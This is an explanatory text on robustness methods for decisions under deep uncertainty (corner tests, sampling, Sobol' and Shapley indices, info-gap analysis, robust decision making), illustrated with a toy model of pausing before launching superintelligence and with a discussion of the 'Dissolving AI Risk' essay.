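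Untiedt and Lodwick recommend treating the search for the highest and lowest values as an optimisation problem, which means checking points where the result levels off inside the box as well as points at its edges. For x·(1 − x) with x between 0 and 1, both ends give 0, while the interior point x = ½ gives the true maximum of ¼. They concede that, although this method sometimes requires checking fewer points than there are corners, it can also require checking many more, or even infinitely many.

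Many models are too complicated for any of this, and the analyst can only run them. The check that takes the least computation is to add a run at the centre of the box. SAS's *Example 7.3 Factorial Design with Center Points* explains that two-level designs assume a nearly linear response and that centre points test this assumption. Minitab, which makes statistical software, says that a centre result above or below the average of the corners is a sign of curvature. In the pause model the corners average −158 and the centre gives −88, so the response is clearly curved. But −88 still favours the short pause, so the check shows that the corners are unreliable without finding the reversal. It also does not identify which parameter causes the curvature.

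Adding a middle value for every parameter is more thorough but takes 3^n runs, or about 3.5 billion for twenty parameters. The pause model needs only nine, and whether the reversal appears in them depends on the middle value chosen for k. The top of k's range is 400 times the bottom, so it makes more sense to space the values by a constant ratio, as 0.005, 0.1 and 2. D is then +75 at P0 = 0.4 and k = 0.1. If the analyst instead uses the midpoint of the range, about 1, the highest D among the nine runs is −13 and the reversal doesn't appear.

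With many parameters, the Morris method can show which ones to sweep. The analyst starts from several points in the box, moves one parameter at a time by a fixed step, and records the change in the result. The analyst then averages the changes for each parameter twice, once with their signs and once without. In mogp-emulator's *Example*, a tutorial for a statistics package, the two averages agree for every parameter because the model is monotone. If they disagree, rises and falls are cancelling out. For k in the pause model, with P0 at 0.2 and three equal steps across the range, D changes by +87, −67 and −35. The average is −5 with signs and 63 without, so k needs a closer look. Agreement is good evidence that the result is monotone but not proof, since a narrow hump can lie between the points.

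Thresholds need separate attention because they are easy to miss in a single line of code. One threshold is harmless if crossing it always pushes D the same way, but the effects of two can cancel at the extremes. Suppose an extended version of the pause model includes a rival who launches a similar system after R years, where R is between six months and ten years. If R is six months, the rival launches before either pause ends. If R is ten years, the rival launches too late to affect either one. Both extremes suggest that the rival doesn't matter to the choice, yet if R is four years, the rival ruins the long pause without affecting the short one. Tests should therefore include values on both sides of every threshold. In this example, the thresholds are one year and eight years, when the two pauses end.

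Feedback between parameters can create a hump where there was none. When k is fixed, D always rises with P0. But suppose that alarm about the risk drives spending on safety, so that k is always five times P0, which fits the best estimates of P0 = 0.2 and k = 1. Then D rises from −132 to −113 as P0 goes from 0.1 to 0.2, but falls to −139 when P0 reaches 0.4. To check for feedback, the analyst asks whether a change in each parameter would lead people to change any of the others.

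### Impossible corners

That example also rules out three of the four corners. If k is five times P0, a risk of 40% always comes with fast progress, and a risk of 10% comes with a k of 0.5. The reversal at P0 = 0.35 and k = 0.25 cannot occur either. The short pause is then better at every possible point, by at least 112 life-years.

The opposite link is just as easy to defend, because a hard technical problem probably means both a high initial risk and slow progress. Setting k = 0.2/P0 fits the same best estimates. At an initial risk of 40%, k is 0.5 and the long pause wins by 110 life-years. Both links are made up, and nobody has measured the real one, but the decision depends on it as much as on the range of either parameter.

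Some impossible corners come from the way an analyst sets up the calculation. A spreadsheet might have one cell for the risk after one year and another for the risk after eight, each with its own range taken from the pause model. A corner test that treats the two as unrelated includes a case in which seven years of safety work raise the risk from 1.4% to 38%, with a D of −635. It also includes a case in which the risk is still near 40% after the first year but falls almost to zero by the eighth, with a D of +330. No values of P0 and k in the box produce either case, and the highest D they can produce is +151. Untiedt and Lodwick's example, x·(1 − x), has the same flaw. If the two copies of x can differ, one corner gives 1, which is four times the true maximum.

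Expert opinion can produce impossible corners too. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's chain into an interactive model and includes estimates from researchers Open Philanthropy asked to review his report. Their answers imply very different risks, with a median of 9.15%, and some reviewers gave no usable set because they were reluctant to accept his six steps. If an analyst takes the highest answer to each question as the top of its range, the all-high corner could combine answers from six different people and describe a view that none of them holds. Running each reviewer's full set of answers avoids this, since every set is a combination that somebody found believable.

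Impossible corners matter only if they change the recommendation. If the model meets the conditions and the same option is best at every corner, the recommendation holds throughout the box, including the part that could occur. If a different option is best at one corner, the analyst has to ask whether that corner describes a possible future. An analyst with a favourite option will be tempted to answer no, so analysts should record their reason for excluding a corner before anyone sees its result.

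## Sampling the whole range of assumptions

Both earlier tests missed the reversal at P0 = 0.35 and k = 0.25 because their runs lay only on a cross or at the corners. To cover the rest of the box, analysts draw many combinations from all over it and calculate D for each. Saltelli and colleagues distinguish two uses of such a sample that modellers often confuse: uncertainty analysis, which measures how widely the results spread, and sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input contributes to that spread.

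### Where to put the runs

In random sampling, a computer picks a random value from each parameter's range, runs the model, and repeats. The chance of finding a reversal depends on the share of the box where reversals occur, however many parameters the model has. If that share is 16%, twenty runs will miss it only about 3% of the time. If a thousand runs find no reversal, the analyst can be 95% confident that reversals fill less than about 0.3% of the box, though the real future could still be in that 0.3%.

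Random points tend to cluster and leave gaps. Latin hypercube sampling spreads points more evenly. As *Least Squares Polynomial Chaos Expansion* (2017) describes, for N runs the analyst divides each parameter's distribution into N equally likely intervals and takes one value from each. The analyst then shuffles each parameter's values and combines them into N runs. With ten runs, exactly one has a P0 between 0.1 and 0.13, one between 0.13 and 0.16, and so on.

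That guarantee covers each parameter separately but not their combinations. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (2022) warns that an unlucky shuffle can put the points roughly along a diagonal and leave a large area unexplored. In the pause model, a diagonal from low P0 and low k to high P0 and high k would miss the reversal, because D never rises above about −72 along it. Some versions of the method avoid this by keeping the points as far apart as possible.

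A third option is a Sobol' sequence, a fixed list of points in which later points fill the gaps between earlier ones. *Exploring multi-dimensional spaces* (Kucherenko, Albrecht and Saltelli, 2015) compared all three methods on test functions with known exact averages. Sobol' sequences generally did best. Latin hypercubes sometimes beat them, but only for a limited set of functions and with few points, so Sobol' sequences seemed the safest choice when the type of function is unknown.

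An analyst who only wants to know whether a reversal exists can search for one directly, with an optimisation program that keeps changing the parameters in whatever direction raises D. Starting from the best estimates, the program would raise P0 and lower k until it reached the maximum of +151. This finds the strongest case against the short pause but doesn't measure how much of the box favours the long one.

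The search works here because D has a single peak. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) reports that a search failed on a harder problem, a wavy test function with three inputs and a failure region in six separate pieces. The search method, which engineers use to find the most likely way for a structure to fail, stopped after 50 runs at a point that made no sense, and the results based on that point were also wrong. Starting the search from many sampled points reduces this danger, but if the search finds nothing, there may still be something it missed.

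### How much of the box favours waiting

With uniform sampling, every value in a parameter's range is equally likely. About 16% of the box then favours the long pause. These reversals all occur where the initial risk is above 23% and k is between about 0.05 and 0.94. The mean of D is −83 life-years and its standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 77. A thousand random runs would estimate the 16% to within about two percentage points.

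The short pause is therefore not robust across the whole box, although it passed both earlier tests. A decision-maker who accepts the sampling distribution and wants to maximise expected life-years would still choose it, because the mean of D is negative.

### Dividing up the spread

Sobol' indices show how much of the variance of D, the square of its standard deviation, comes from each input. Vannucci (2026), in *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data*, gives the standard definitions. For an input X, the first-order index is

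S = Var( E[D | X] ) / Var(D)

E[D | X] is the average of D when X has a given value and all the other inputs vary. If that average changes a lot as X moves, S is high. It is also the share of the variance that an analyst could expect to remove by learning the true value of X. The total index is

T = E( Var[D | all inputs except X] ) / Var(D)

T is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst knew everything except X. It includes the effect of X alone and all its interactions with other inputs, so the gap between T and S measures those interactions.

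The pause model is simple enough to calculate these by hand. Averaged over k, D equals −212.9 + 519.4·P0, which has a variance of about 2,023 over P0's range. Averaged over P0, D has a variance of about 3,477 as k varies. The total variance of D is 5,917, so the remaining 417 comes from the interaction between P0 and k.

| Source of the spread | Share of the variance of D |
|---|---|
| P0 alone | 0.34 |
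| k alone | 0.59 |
| Interaction of P0 and k | 0.07 |

The total indices are 0.41 for P0 and 0.66 for k. They add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. The ranking is the opposite of the one in the tornado diagram.

For larger models, analysts estimate the indices from two independent samples of N runs each. They copy the first sample once for every parameter, and in each copy they replace that parameter's column with the one from the second sample. Vannucci puts the total at N(p + 2) runs for p parameters. With N = 1,000, a model with twenty parameters needs 22,000 runs, compared with more than a million for a full corner test.

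### Why a small interaction can hide a reversal

In this model, changing one assumption at a time missed a reversal covering a sixth of the box, even though the interaction share was only 7%. That share is an average over the whole box, and the interaction is much stronger in some places than in others. At its peak, the interaction adds about 59 life-years to D, roughly three times its typical size. A small interaction share is therefore not enough to conclude that the two assumptions act almost separately and can be tested one at a time.

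A more basic problem is that the variance of D does not depend on where D lies relative to zero. If the long pause had an extra benefit worth 200 life-years in every future, it would win everywhere in the box, and if it had an equal extra harm instead, it would lose everywhere. The Sobol' indices would be the same in both cases, because adding a constant to D does not change its variance. An analyst can use them to choose which assumption to study in order to forecast D better, but not to find out whether the choice ever reverses.

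One remedy is to calculate the indices for the choice itself, which Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, call target sensitivity analysis. The analyst replaces the model's output with 1 if an event happens (here, that D is positive) and 0 if it does not. The shares become about 0.20 for P0, 0.33 for k and 0.47 for the interaction, so nearly half of the variation in the choice depends on the two assumptions in combination. Even at the k most favourable to waiting, the long pause is the better choice for only 55% of the values of P0. In a more extreme case, the test function with six failure regions, none of the three inputs by itself had much effect on failure, but all three had high total indices.

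These shares also determine how much an analyst gains from using a Latin hypercube instead of random sampling. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* explains that the method removes the sampling error due to the inputs' separate effects but leaves the error due to their interactions. In the pause model, a large Latin hypercube sample estimates the mean of D about as accurately as a random sample fourteen times its size. For the share of the box that favours waiting, it is only about as accurate as a random sample twice its size.

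### When a share is a probability

To sample, an analyst must decide how often to draw each value. Even a uniform distribution involves a choice, because the analyst can apply it to k, to the logarithm of k, or to the percentage of risk removed each year, which is the scale in Bostrom's tables. All three cover the same range of safety progress but weight the values within it differently. In the first three rows of the next table, P0 is uniform. In the last row, both parameters have triangular distributions, which make values near the best estimate the most likely and those at the ends the least.

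| How the analyst draws the values | Share favouring the long pause | Mean D (life-years per person) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in k | 16% | −83 |
| Uniform in the logarithm of k | 18% | −75 |
| Uniform in the percentage of risk removed each year | 25% | −55 |
| Triangular, highest at the best estimates | 8% | −90 |

Every row uses the same ranges, but the share varies by a factor of three. The first two rows are close partly by luck. The logarithmic scale puts half the draws below k = 0.1, compared with only 5% under uniform sampling. This mostly replaces very fast progress with very slow progress, and both favour the short pause.

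Saltelli and colleagues therefore require a sensitivity method to account for the shape of each input's distribution as well as its range. An analyst may read the 16% as a probability only if the decision-maker accepts the model and accepts that the distribution describes how likely the different values are, including any links between the parameters. A factory that has measured thousands of parts can often meet that standard, but for the risk from superintelligence, the parties disagree about those probabilities.

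Without such agreement, the 16% describes only the box of assumptions that was sampled, and the analyst should report it with the ranges and the sampling rule. It can still be useful. In all four rows, the long pause sometimes wins, but the short one does better on average. The samples also show where each option does badly, which is how robust decision making uses them.

### Assumptions that move together

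All of these calculations draw P0 and k independently. But as the corner test showed, high risk could plausibly come with either fast or slow progress. Keeping the uniform distributions and changing only the link gives very different results:

| Link between P0 and k | Share favouring the long pause |
|---|---|
| Highest P0 always with highest k | 0% |
| Independent | 16% |
| Highest P0 always with lowest k | 30% |

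The first and last rows are the two extremes, in which one parameter completely determines the other. An analyst could study each parameter's distribution carefully and still not know which row applies. The basic Latin hypercube method also assumes independence, although *Least Squares Polynomial Chaos Expansion* notes that versions for correlated inputs exist.

Correlation between inputs also undermines the Sobol' indices, because learning one input then gives information about another, and the variance no longer splits cleanly into separate effects and interactions. Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend Shapley effects, which use a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among cooperating players. The analyst adds the inputs one at a time, records how much more of the variance each one accounts for, and averages over every possible order. The shares are never negative and add up to 1.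 When P0 and k are independent, the rule splits their interaction equally, giving them shares of 0.38 and 0.62. If P0 completely determined k, each would get half.

The rule divides the variance for a given correlation, but the analyst still has to supply the correlation. If nobody can estimate it, the analyst can repeat the sampling with several correlations, as in the table.

### The "Dissolving AI Risk" dispute

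*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, a well-known essay from 2022, applied sampling to the risk of AI catastrophe, and its result depended heavily on both the choice of average and the assumption of independence. Alex Bates, a health economist who posted the essay under the name Froolow, surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least partly expert. The respondents estimated the probabilities in a modified version of Carlsmith's chain, which took the invention of advanced AI as given and counted only catastrophes from AI that was out of human control.

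Bates borrowed his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have seen no alien civilisations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers to get one possible level of risk. It repeated this process 5,000 times.

The risk was below 3% in about half of the samples, although multiplying the survey's average answers gave 18.7%. The results skew low because the risk is a product of probabilities. A single answer of 5% keeps the whole product at or below 5%, since none of the other probabilities can exceed 100%. Still, about 5% of the samples had a risk of 50% or more.

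The headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate it, Bates converted each sampled probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), averaged the logarithms of the odds, and converted the result back to a probability. The arithmetic mean of the same samples is about 9.7%. The difference mattered because he had entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that had named 3% as an estimate low enough to change its plans substantially. Only the geometric mean was below that threshold.

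The arithmetic mean is the right one for choosing between actions by their expected results. Suppose half of the possible futures carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and half carry 50%. Someone who doesn't know which future is coming faces a 25.5% risk, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9.1%. In the essay's own samples, if 5% of futures have a risk of at least 50%, those futures alone add at least 2.5 percentage points to the arithmetic mean, which is already more than 1.6%. In the pause model, D is linear in P0, so if P0 and k are independent, the average of D depends on P0 only through P0's arithmetic mean.

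The geometric mean is easier to justify when an analyst is combining several people's forecasts of the same event, since it gives less weight to a single very high estimate. That reason doesn't apply to the 5,000 samples, which were not forecasts from 5,000 people. Bates replied to critics that he had only a weak preference for the geometric mean, and that his main point was the shape of the distribution. A funder might want different strategies for low-risk and high-risk worlds, and should then spend more on finding out which it faces. This argument holds whichever average is used, provided the distribution is sound.

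The independence assumption is the weaker part of the essay. If one expert gives each of the six steps a 20% probability and another gives each 90%, their overall estimates are 0.006% and 53%, which average 27%. If the computer instead picks one of the two experts' answers at random for each step, the average falls to 2.8%, because most samples contain at least two of the low answers. Mixing answers this way is reasonable if the experts' errors at different steps are unrelated. But if one expert is more worried about AI in general, mixing produces combinations of estimates that neither expert believes.

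Bates checked for this after readers raised it. When he kept each respondent's answers together, the arithmetic mean was about 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds was 2.3%. Missing survey answers make the comparison inexact, but independent sampling seems to have cut the arithmetic mean by nearly half. He thought an error this large was tolerable when the uncertainty spanned a factor of ten or more. The choice of average still mattered more than the sampling method for a funder with a threshold of 3%.

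The essay later won a third prize of $25,000 in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. In *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, Schukraft cautions that the judges did not endorse every argument or conclusion in the winning entries. Bates had left doubts about the chain itself to a second essay, and sampling from the survey answers could not have resolved them.

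## Info-gap analysis: how wrong the estimate may be

Sampling needs a probability distribution, and the parties to a decision may not agree on one. Info-gap analysis works without probabilities. The analyst starts from the best estimates and asks how wrong they could be before an option stops giving a result the decision-maker can accept. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the method and set out its main definitions in *Robust Rationality and Decisions Under Severe Uncertainty* (2000). The name refers to the gap between what people know and what they would need to know to find the ideal solution.

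### Robustness and opportuneness

*Uncertainty in the association between socio-demographic characteristics and mental health* lists three components of an info-gap analysis: a system model, a performance requirement and a model of uncertainty. In the pause decision, the system model is the formula for V, and the requirement is the number of life-years, r, that the decision-maker considers good enough.

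Info-gap analysis models uncertainty as a family of nested sets. The set U(a) contains every combination of P0 and k within a distance a of the best estimates. At a = 0 it contains only the best estimates, and it expands as a grows. The distance a is called the horizon of uncertainty. It has no upper limit, because the analyst cannot say how large the error might be. The theory does not rank the points in a set by likelihood.

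The robustness of a delay of T years is

â(T, r) = the largest a for which V(T) ≥ r at every point in U(a)

If an option misses the requirement even at the best estimates, its robustness is zero. The theory recommends the option with the highest robustness.

Opportuneness is the counterpart of robustness for good surprises. It is the smallest a at which at least one point in U(a) gives a result as good as some hoped-for level, so a lower value is better. If the hoped-for level is 1,300 life-years, the short pause would reach it with P0 about 20% lower and k about 20% higher than estimated. The long pause could not reach it at any values of P0 and k, because it is worth only 1,153 life-years even with no risk. *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, a later essay by Ben-Haim, suggests using opportuneness to break a tie between options that are about equally robust.

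According to *Supporting Fisheries Management by Means of Complex Models*, analysts usually calculate robustness by trying parameter values farther and farther from the reference values until some combination fails the requirement. The result is reliable only if they find the worst combination at each distance. In a complicated model, this search has all the difficulties of the corner test.

### Robustness curves for the two pauses

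Both parameters may be wrong by up to a fraction a, so P0 lies between 0.2·(1 − a) and 0.2·(1 + a), and k between 1 − a and 1 + a. A higher initial risk or slower progress always reduces the value of either pause, so the worst point for each a is the corner where P0 = 0.2·(1 + a) and k = 1 − a. The corner test failed for D because D has a hump, but neither pause's own value has one.

The short pause is worth at least 1,100 life-years as long as the risk at launch is no more than 19.5%. For the long pause, the limit is 4.7%, because more people have died by then. Finding the a at which the worst corner reaches each limit gives the robustness:

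| Required life-years | Robustness of the short pause | Robustness of the long pause |
|---|---|---|
| 850 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 1,100 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| 1,150 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| 1,200 | 0.27 | 0 |

If the requirement is 1,100 life-years, the long pause is more robust than the short one, although it is worth 113 fewer life-years at the best estimates. Eight years is long enough for safety work to remove most of the risk even if progress is much slower than expected. If both estimates are wrong by 40% in the bad direction, the short pause's value falls from 1,266 to 1,157 life-years, while the long pause's falls only from 1,153 to 1,151.

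When robustness is plotted against the requirement, the curves for the two pauses cross at a requirement of about 1,150 life-years and an error of about 42%. That is also the smallest error that can reverse the choice from the short pause to the long one. At that error, the two pauses are equally good when P0 is 0.28 and k is 0.58. (The break-even value of P0 was also 42%, by coincidence.) Info-gap analysis finds a reversal that the corner test missed, because the worst corner moves outwards from the best estimates as the error a grows and passes through the intermediate values of k where the long pause does better.

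The curves cross again near 860 life-years. Below that level, the requirement is missed only when there is almost no safety progress. In that case, seven more years of waiting add too little safety to make up for the deaths during the wait. The long pause is therefore more robust for modest requirements but not for very low ones.

Ben-Haim proves that, under mild conditions, robustness always falls as the requirement rises. He calls this a gambler's theorem because the decision-maker must accept a smaller reward to be safer against error, even though the calculation involves no probabilities. Robustness is zero when the requirement equals the value predicted by the best estimates, so an analyst who predicts 1,266 life-years from the short pause leaves no room for an unfavourable error in either estimate.

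The decision-maker does not have to fix the requirement in advance. Where the curve is steep, lowering the requirement slightly may add much robustness, and where it is flat, raising the requirement reduces robustness only a little. But an analyst who has seen the curves can also choose the requirement that favours a preferred option, which here means 1,100 for the long pause or 1,200 for the short one.

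### Why settle for good enough

Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for choosing an option that meets a requirement instead of looking for the best one. Ben-Haim argues that people often want this even when they talk about maximising. A stockbroker may promise to maximise a client's wealth, but at the end of the year boast of having beaten other brokers. The owner of a firm may want it to last as long as possible, but be content to feel confident that it will last another 40 years.

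His main argument is that someone who maximises picks the option with the highest predicted value, but under severe uncertainty the model's prediction may be "grievously wrong". Adding probabilities to the model doesn't solve this, because they may be wrong too, especially for rare events. *What Makes A Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011) goes further and proposes that robust satisficing should replace maximising expected utility as the standard of rational choice under such uncertainty.

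The argument is strongest for what Ben-Haim calls an innovation dilemma, where a new option looks better than the familiar one but is much more uncertain. If the familiar option reliably meets a critical need, there is little reason to gamble on the new one. If it clearly does not, the new one is worth trying. A change in the decision-maker's requirement can therefore change the preferred option without any new evidence.

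A requirement also discards information. With r at 1,100, a result of 1,101 life-years counts as a success and 1,099 as a failure, while 1,266 counts for no more than 1,101. This is harder to defend for life-years than for a bridge that has to carry a certain load, because each extra year benefits somebody and nothing special happens at 1,100. One natural requirement in Bostrom's model is the 40 years that people would have on average without superintelligence. But both pauses meet it everywhere in the box, where the lowest value is 713, so it does not help to choose between them. A higher requirement has to come from the decision-maker, who should be able to say why a result below it would be unacceptable.

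### How to measure an error

Because the range for k is so wide, an analyst may prefer to measure distance in k on a logarithmic scale instead of as a fractional error, so that halving k always counts as the same distance. Let the worst point in each set be P0 = 0.2·(1 + a) and k = 200^(−a). At a = 1, this point is the worst corner of the original box, where P0 is 0.4 and k is 0.005.

| Required life-years | Short pause, logarithmic scale | Long pause, logarithmic scale | More robust on this scale | More robust with fractional errors |
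|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.44 | short | long |
| 1,100 | 0.26 | 0.29 | long | long |
| 1,145 | 0.18 | 0.16 | short | long |
| 1,200 | 0.10 | 0 | short | short |

With the same pauses and best estimates, the long pause now leads only slightly at a requirement of 1,100 life-years and no longer leads at 1,000 or 1,145. On this scale, it is more robust only for requirements between about 1,020 and 1,137 life-years.

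The ranking shifts because the two scales pair errors in k and P0 differently. With fractional errors, k falls to a quarter of its estimate at a = 0.75, when P0 has risen by 75%. On the logarithmic scale, k falls to a quarter at a = 0.26, when P0 has risen by 26%. The logarithmic scale therefore puts more weight on slow progress, which does more damage to the case for the long pause. Because the scales differ in this way, comparing 0.29 on one with 0.75 on the other does not show that the long pause has become less robust.

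Any single number for distance implies a judgement about how large an error in one parameter is as serious as a given error in another. McPhail and colleagues left info-gap metrics out of their 2018 comparison of robustness measures partly because these metrics assume that uncertainty grows at the same rate for every factor (quoted in Sniedovich 2022, *Review 1-2022*). An analyst can use different rates, as on the logarithmic scale, but then has to justify them. If evidence shows that k could easily be wrong by a factor of ten and P0 only by a factor of two, the sets should reflect that. Without such evidence, the analyst should repeat the calculation with several distance measures and report whether the ranking changes.

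### When the robust option is also the better bet

Robustness is a distance from the estimate, not a probability of success. Ben-Haim (2011) argues that preferring robust options can be justified without probabilistic assumptions, although he does not consider all of his arguments incontrovertible. He also claims, more boldly, that the more robust option is often more likely to meet the requirement. When it is, he calls robustness a proxy for probability.

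Ben-Haim illustrates this with a choice between keeping a familiar option, whose value is known exactly, and adopting an uncertain new one. If the familiar option meets the requirement, keeping it is certain to succeed. If it doesn't, keeping it is certain to fail, so the new option is at least as likely to succeed. Either way, the decision-maker can choose the better bet without knowing any probabilities for the new option. He also points to evidence of robust strategies among foraging animals and in financial markets, where competition should weed out bad bettors.

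When both options are uncertain, the claim needs extra conditions. *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014) gives a theorem with necessary and sufficient conditions for the two rankings to agree. *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim, 2016) covers a version based on two conditions, monotonicity and coherence. These theorems show when a decision-maker can make a good bet with limited information, but establishing that their conditions hold requires knowing something about the unknown distribution.

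The pause model shows how the claim can fail. With a requirement of 1,100 life-years, the long pause is more robust than the short pause on both scales. If an analyst samples P0 and k uniformly from the box, the long pause is also more likely to meet the requirement, succeeding in 90% of cases compared with 86% for the short pause. If the analyst samples the logarithm of k uniformly instead, the long pause is less likely to succeed despite being more robust, at 39% compared with 53%, because many more of the draws have progress so slow that eight years of safety work achieve little.

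### Uncertainty about the shape of a relationship

The sets can also contain whole functions, which gives info-gap analysis a reach that the earlier tests lack. In one of Ben-Haim's examples, a manufacturer decides how many items to produce. The price is known, but the cost of producing q items may differ from the estimate by up to a·ψ(q), where ψ(q) sets the width of an envelope around the estimated cost curve. The true curve can have any shape inside the envelope. The robustness of producing q items is

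(estimated profit − required profit) / ψ(q)

so it is the safety margin divided by the rate at which the possible error grows.

The same approach works for the risk of catastrophe. The pause model assumes the risk falls along the curve 0.2·e^(−t), where t is the number of years from now. An info-gap analyst can treat this curve as an estimate and allow any curve within an envelope around it. The risk might then fall quickly and level off after two years, or start to rise again as systems become more capable. No choice of the parameters P0 and k produces either curve.

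For a fixed launch date, only the risk on that date affects V, so the robustness is easy to calculate. With a requirement of 1,100 life-years and an envelope of the same width at all dates, the short pause is more robust. It still succeeds if the risk at launch is up to 12.2 percentage points above the estimate, compared with 4.7 points for the long pause. If the width is instead proportional to the estimated risk, the long pause is far more robust. It succeeds with a risk of up to about 700 times the estimate, because the estimate for year eight is less than 0.01%, compared with 2.7 times for the short pause.

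Neither envelope is obviously right. The proportional one implies that the forecast, in percentage points, is about a thousand times more accurate for year eight than for year one, which is hard to believe. The constant-width one ignores that forecasts usually get worse with time, and an envelope that widened over the years would count further against the long pause. The analyst has replaced an assumption about the curve's shape with one about the size of its errors. That is an improvement if people know more about the errors than about the curve, but neither envelope covers an omission such as a rival developer.

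### Sniedovich's objections

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has campaigned against info-gap theory since 2006 and calls it "voodoo decision making". He sets out his case at length in *Review 2-2022* (2022). Two of his objections dispute that the theory is new, and the third is that it does not suit deep uncertainty.

The first is that info-gap robustness restates the stability radius, a measure that engineers and mathematicians have used since the 1960s. The stability radius is the size of the largest neighbourhood around a reference point in which a system remains stable. If "stable" means "meets the requirement", this is the definition of info-gap robustness. This overlap weakens the claim that info-gap theory is radically new, but an old method can still give useful answers.

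Sniedovich also proves that the theory is a form of maximin, the rule associated with the mathematician Abraham Wald, which ranks options by their worst possible outcomes. The proof describes the analysis as a game in which the decision-maker picks an option and a value of a, and an opponent then picks the most damaging point in U(a). If the option still meets the requirement there, the decision-maker's score is a; otherwise it is zero. The highest score the decision-maker can guarantee is the robustness of the most robust option.

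Ben-Haim replies that the two methods answer different questions. Worst-case analysis measures how bad the worst outcome is, so the analyst must know where the possibilities end. Info-gap analysis measures how wrong the model can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable. The methods can also lead to different recommendations. In the worst corner of the box, the short pause is worth 823 life-years and the long pause 713, so the short pause is better under a worst-case analysis of the whole box. Under info-gap analysis, the long pause is better if the requirement is 1,100.

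Sniedovich answers that such comparisons are between maximin models of two different problems, because only one model includes the requirement. He is right about the mathematics, as the game above proves, but Ben-Haim is right that the two models can give an analyst different answers. In practice, the models differ in what the decision-maker has to supply. *Info-gap management of public health Policy for TB with HIV-prevalence* describes the info-gap method as well suited to policy because the decision-maker has to state which outcomes are acceptable but doesn't need to know the worst case.

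That can be an advantage when the worst case is uninformative. If the risk at launch could be anything up to 100%, the worst outcome for either pause is that everyone dies at launch, after 0.99 years of life with a one-year pause or 7.25 with an eight-year pause. The rule would therefore favour waiting as long as possible, whatever the evidence about safety. But Sniedovich correctly rejects the stronger claim, made in some of the info-gap literature, that unbounded uncertainty usually means there is no worst case. The sine function, for example, has a lowest value even though its input can be any number.

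The most serious objection is that the analysis is local. It expands the set around the best estimate only until it meets the first failure. Sniedovich illustrates this with a small square around the estimate, inside a large rectangle of possibilities. The analyst knows nothing about how the option performs in the rest of the rectangle, which Sniedovich calls No-man's Land. Under deep uncertainty, the estimate may be little better than a guess, and there is no reason to think the truth is close to it. Sniedovich's *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory* compares this to putting a rumour into a model and claiming to get a reliable decision out.

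Sniedovich quotes others who share the concern. McPhail and colleagues gave localness as their other reason for excluding info-gap metrics. Hayes and colleagues published a review of the theory's use in ecology in 2013, and their main worries included sensitivity to the initial estimates, the local analysis and arbitrary choices in the error model.

Ben-Haim replies that every theory of robustness starts from the analyst's models and that this does not make info-gap analysis local. He argues that confidence is justified only near the estimate if the robustness is small, but over a wide area if it is large. The reply works for a single option with a large safe region. If the short pause met its requirement throughout the box, it would not matter that the analysis had started at the centre. But to call a robustness of 0.75 large, the analyst needs some idea of how wrong the estimates could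 be, which info-gap theory assumes is unknown. Ben-Haim leaves this to the analyst's judgement.

The reply is weaker when the analyst uses robustness to rank options, because the option with the larger safe region may do worse outside it. If the initial risk turns out to be 15% and k only 0.05, the long pause is worth 1,038 life-years and misses the 1,100 requirement, while the short pause is worth 1,172 and meets it. This point is in the box but outside both safe regions, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

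The ranking can also depend on the best estimates from which the analysis starts. Values of 0.15 and 1 for k are both well inside the range. If the best estimate of k were 0.15 instead of 1, the long pause would be worth only 1,084 life-years at the best estimates, so its robustness for a requirement of 1,100 would be zero. The short pause would have a robustness of 0.11 and would be the better choice.

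An analyst can partly address this problem by repeating the calculation from each party's best estimates. If the same option is the most robust from every starting point, the parties can agree on it without agreeing on the estimates. If not, as with the two values of k here, the analyst has found a disagreement that affects the decision. The repeated calculation still finds only the failure nearest to each starting point, so the analyst needs a wider search, such as the one in robust decision making, to find where else a plan fails.

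## Robust decision making: finding where a plan fails

Robust decision making (RDM) searches the whole box for failures, whereas info-gap analysis stops at the failure nearest to the best estimates. Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND developed RDM around 2000. The analyst runs every option through a large set of futures, each of which is a complete set of values for the uncertain parameters, such as P0 = 0.35 and k = 0.25. The analyst then describes the futures in which an option does badly and uses that description to design a better option.

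In a conventional decision analysis, the parties first agree on probabilities and then calculate the best option. With RDM, they see the conditions in which each option fails before anyone has to say how likely those conditions are, so two people who disagree about the risk from AI can work from the same results.

### The five steps

1. The parties frame the decision with the analyst. They list the options, the uncertainties they cannot control, the relationships that connect actions to outcomes, and the measures of success.
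2. The analyst runs every option in every future and stores the results.
3. The analyst searches the results for the conditions under which an option fails. This step is called scenario discovery.
4. The parties compare the trade-offs between options and judge whether the conditions for failure are likely enough to matter.
5. They design an option that avoids some of the failures, add it to the list, and go back to an earlier step.

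In *Tough enough?*, a philosophical study of the method, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) describe an early application by Robalino and Lempert, who asked whether governments should add technology subsidies to a carbon tax. Their model simulated many energy users choosing between technologies. It had thirty uncertain inputs, far too many to test every combination of values, so a search algorithm picked 1,611 futures that differed as much as possible. The tax and subsidy together could beat the tax alone if users' preferences varied and either the new technologies improved with scale or users learned about them by adopting them. Robalino and Lempert then mapped which policy was better for different probabilities of severe climate damage and of an economy that met these conditions, so readers could find the better policy given their own estimates.

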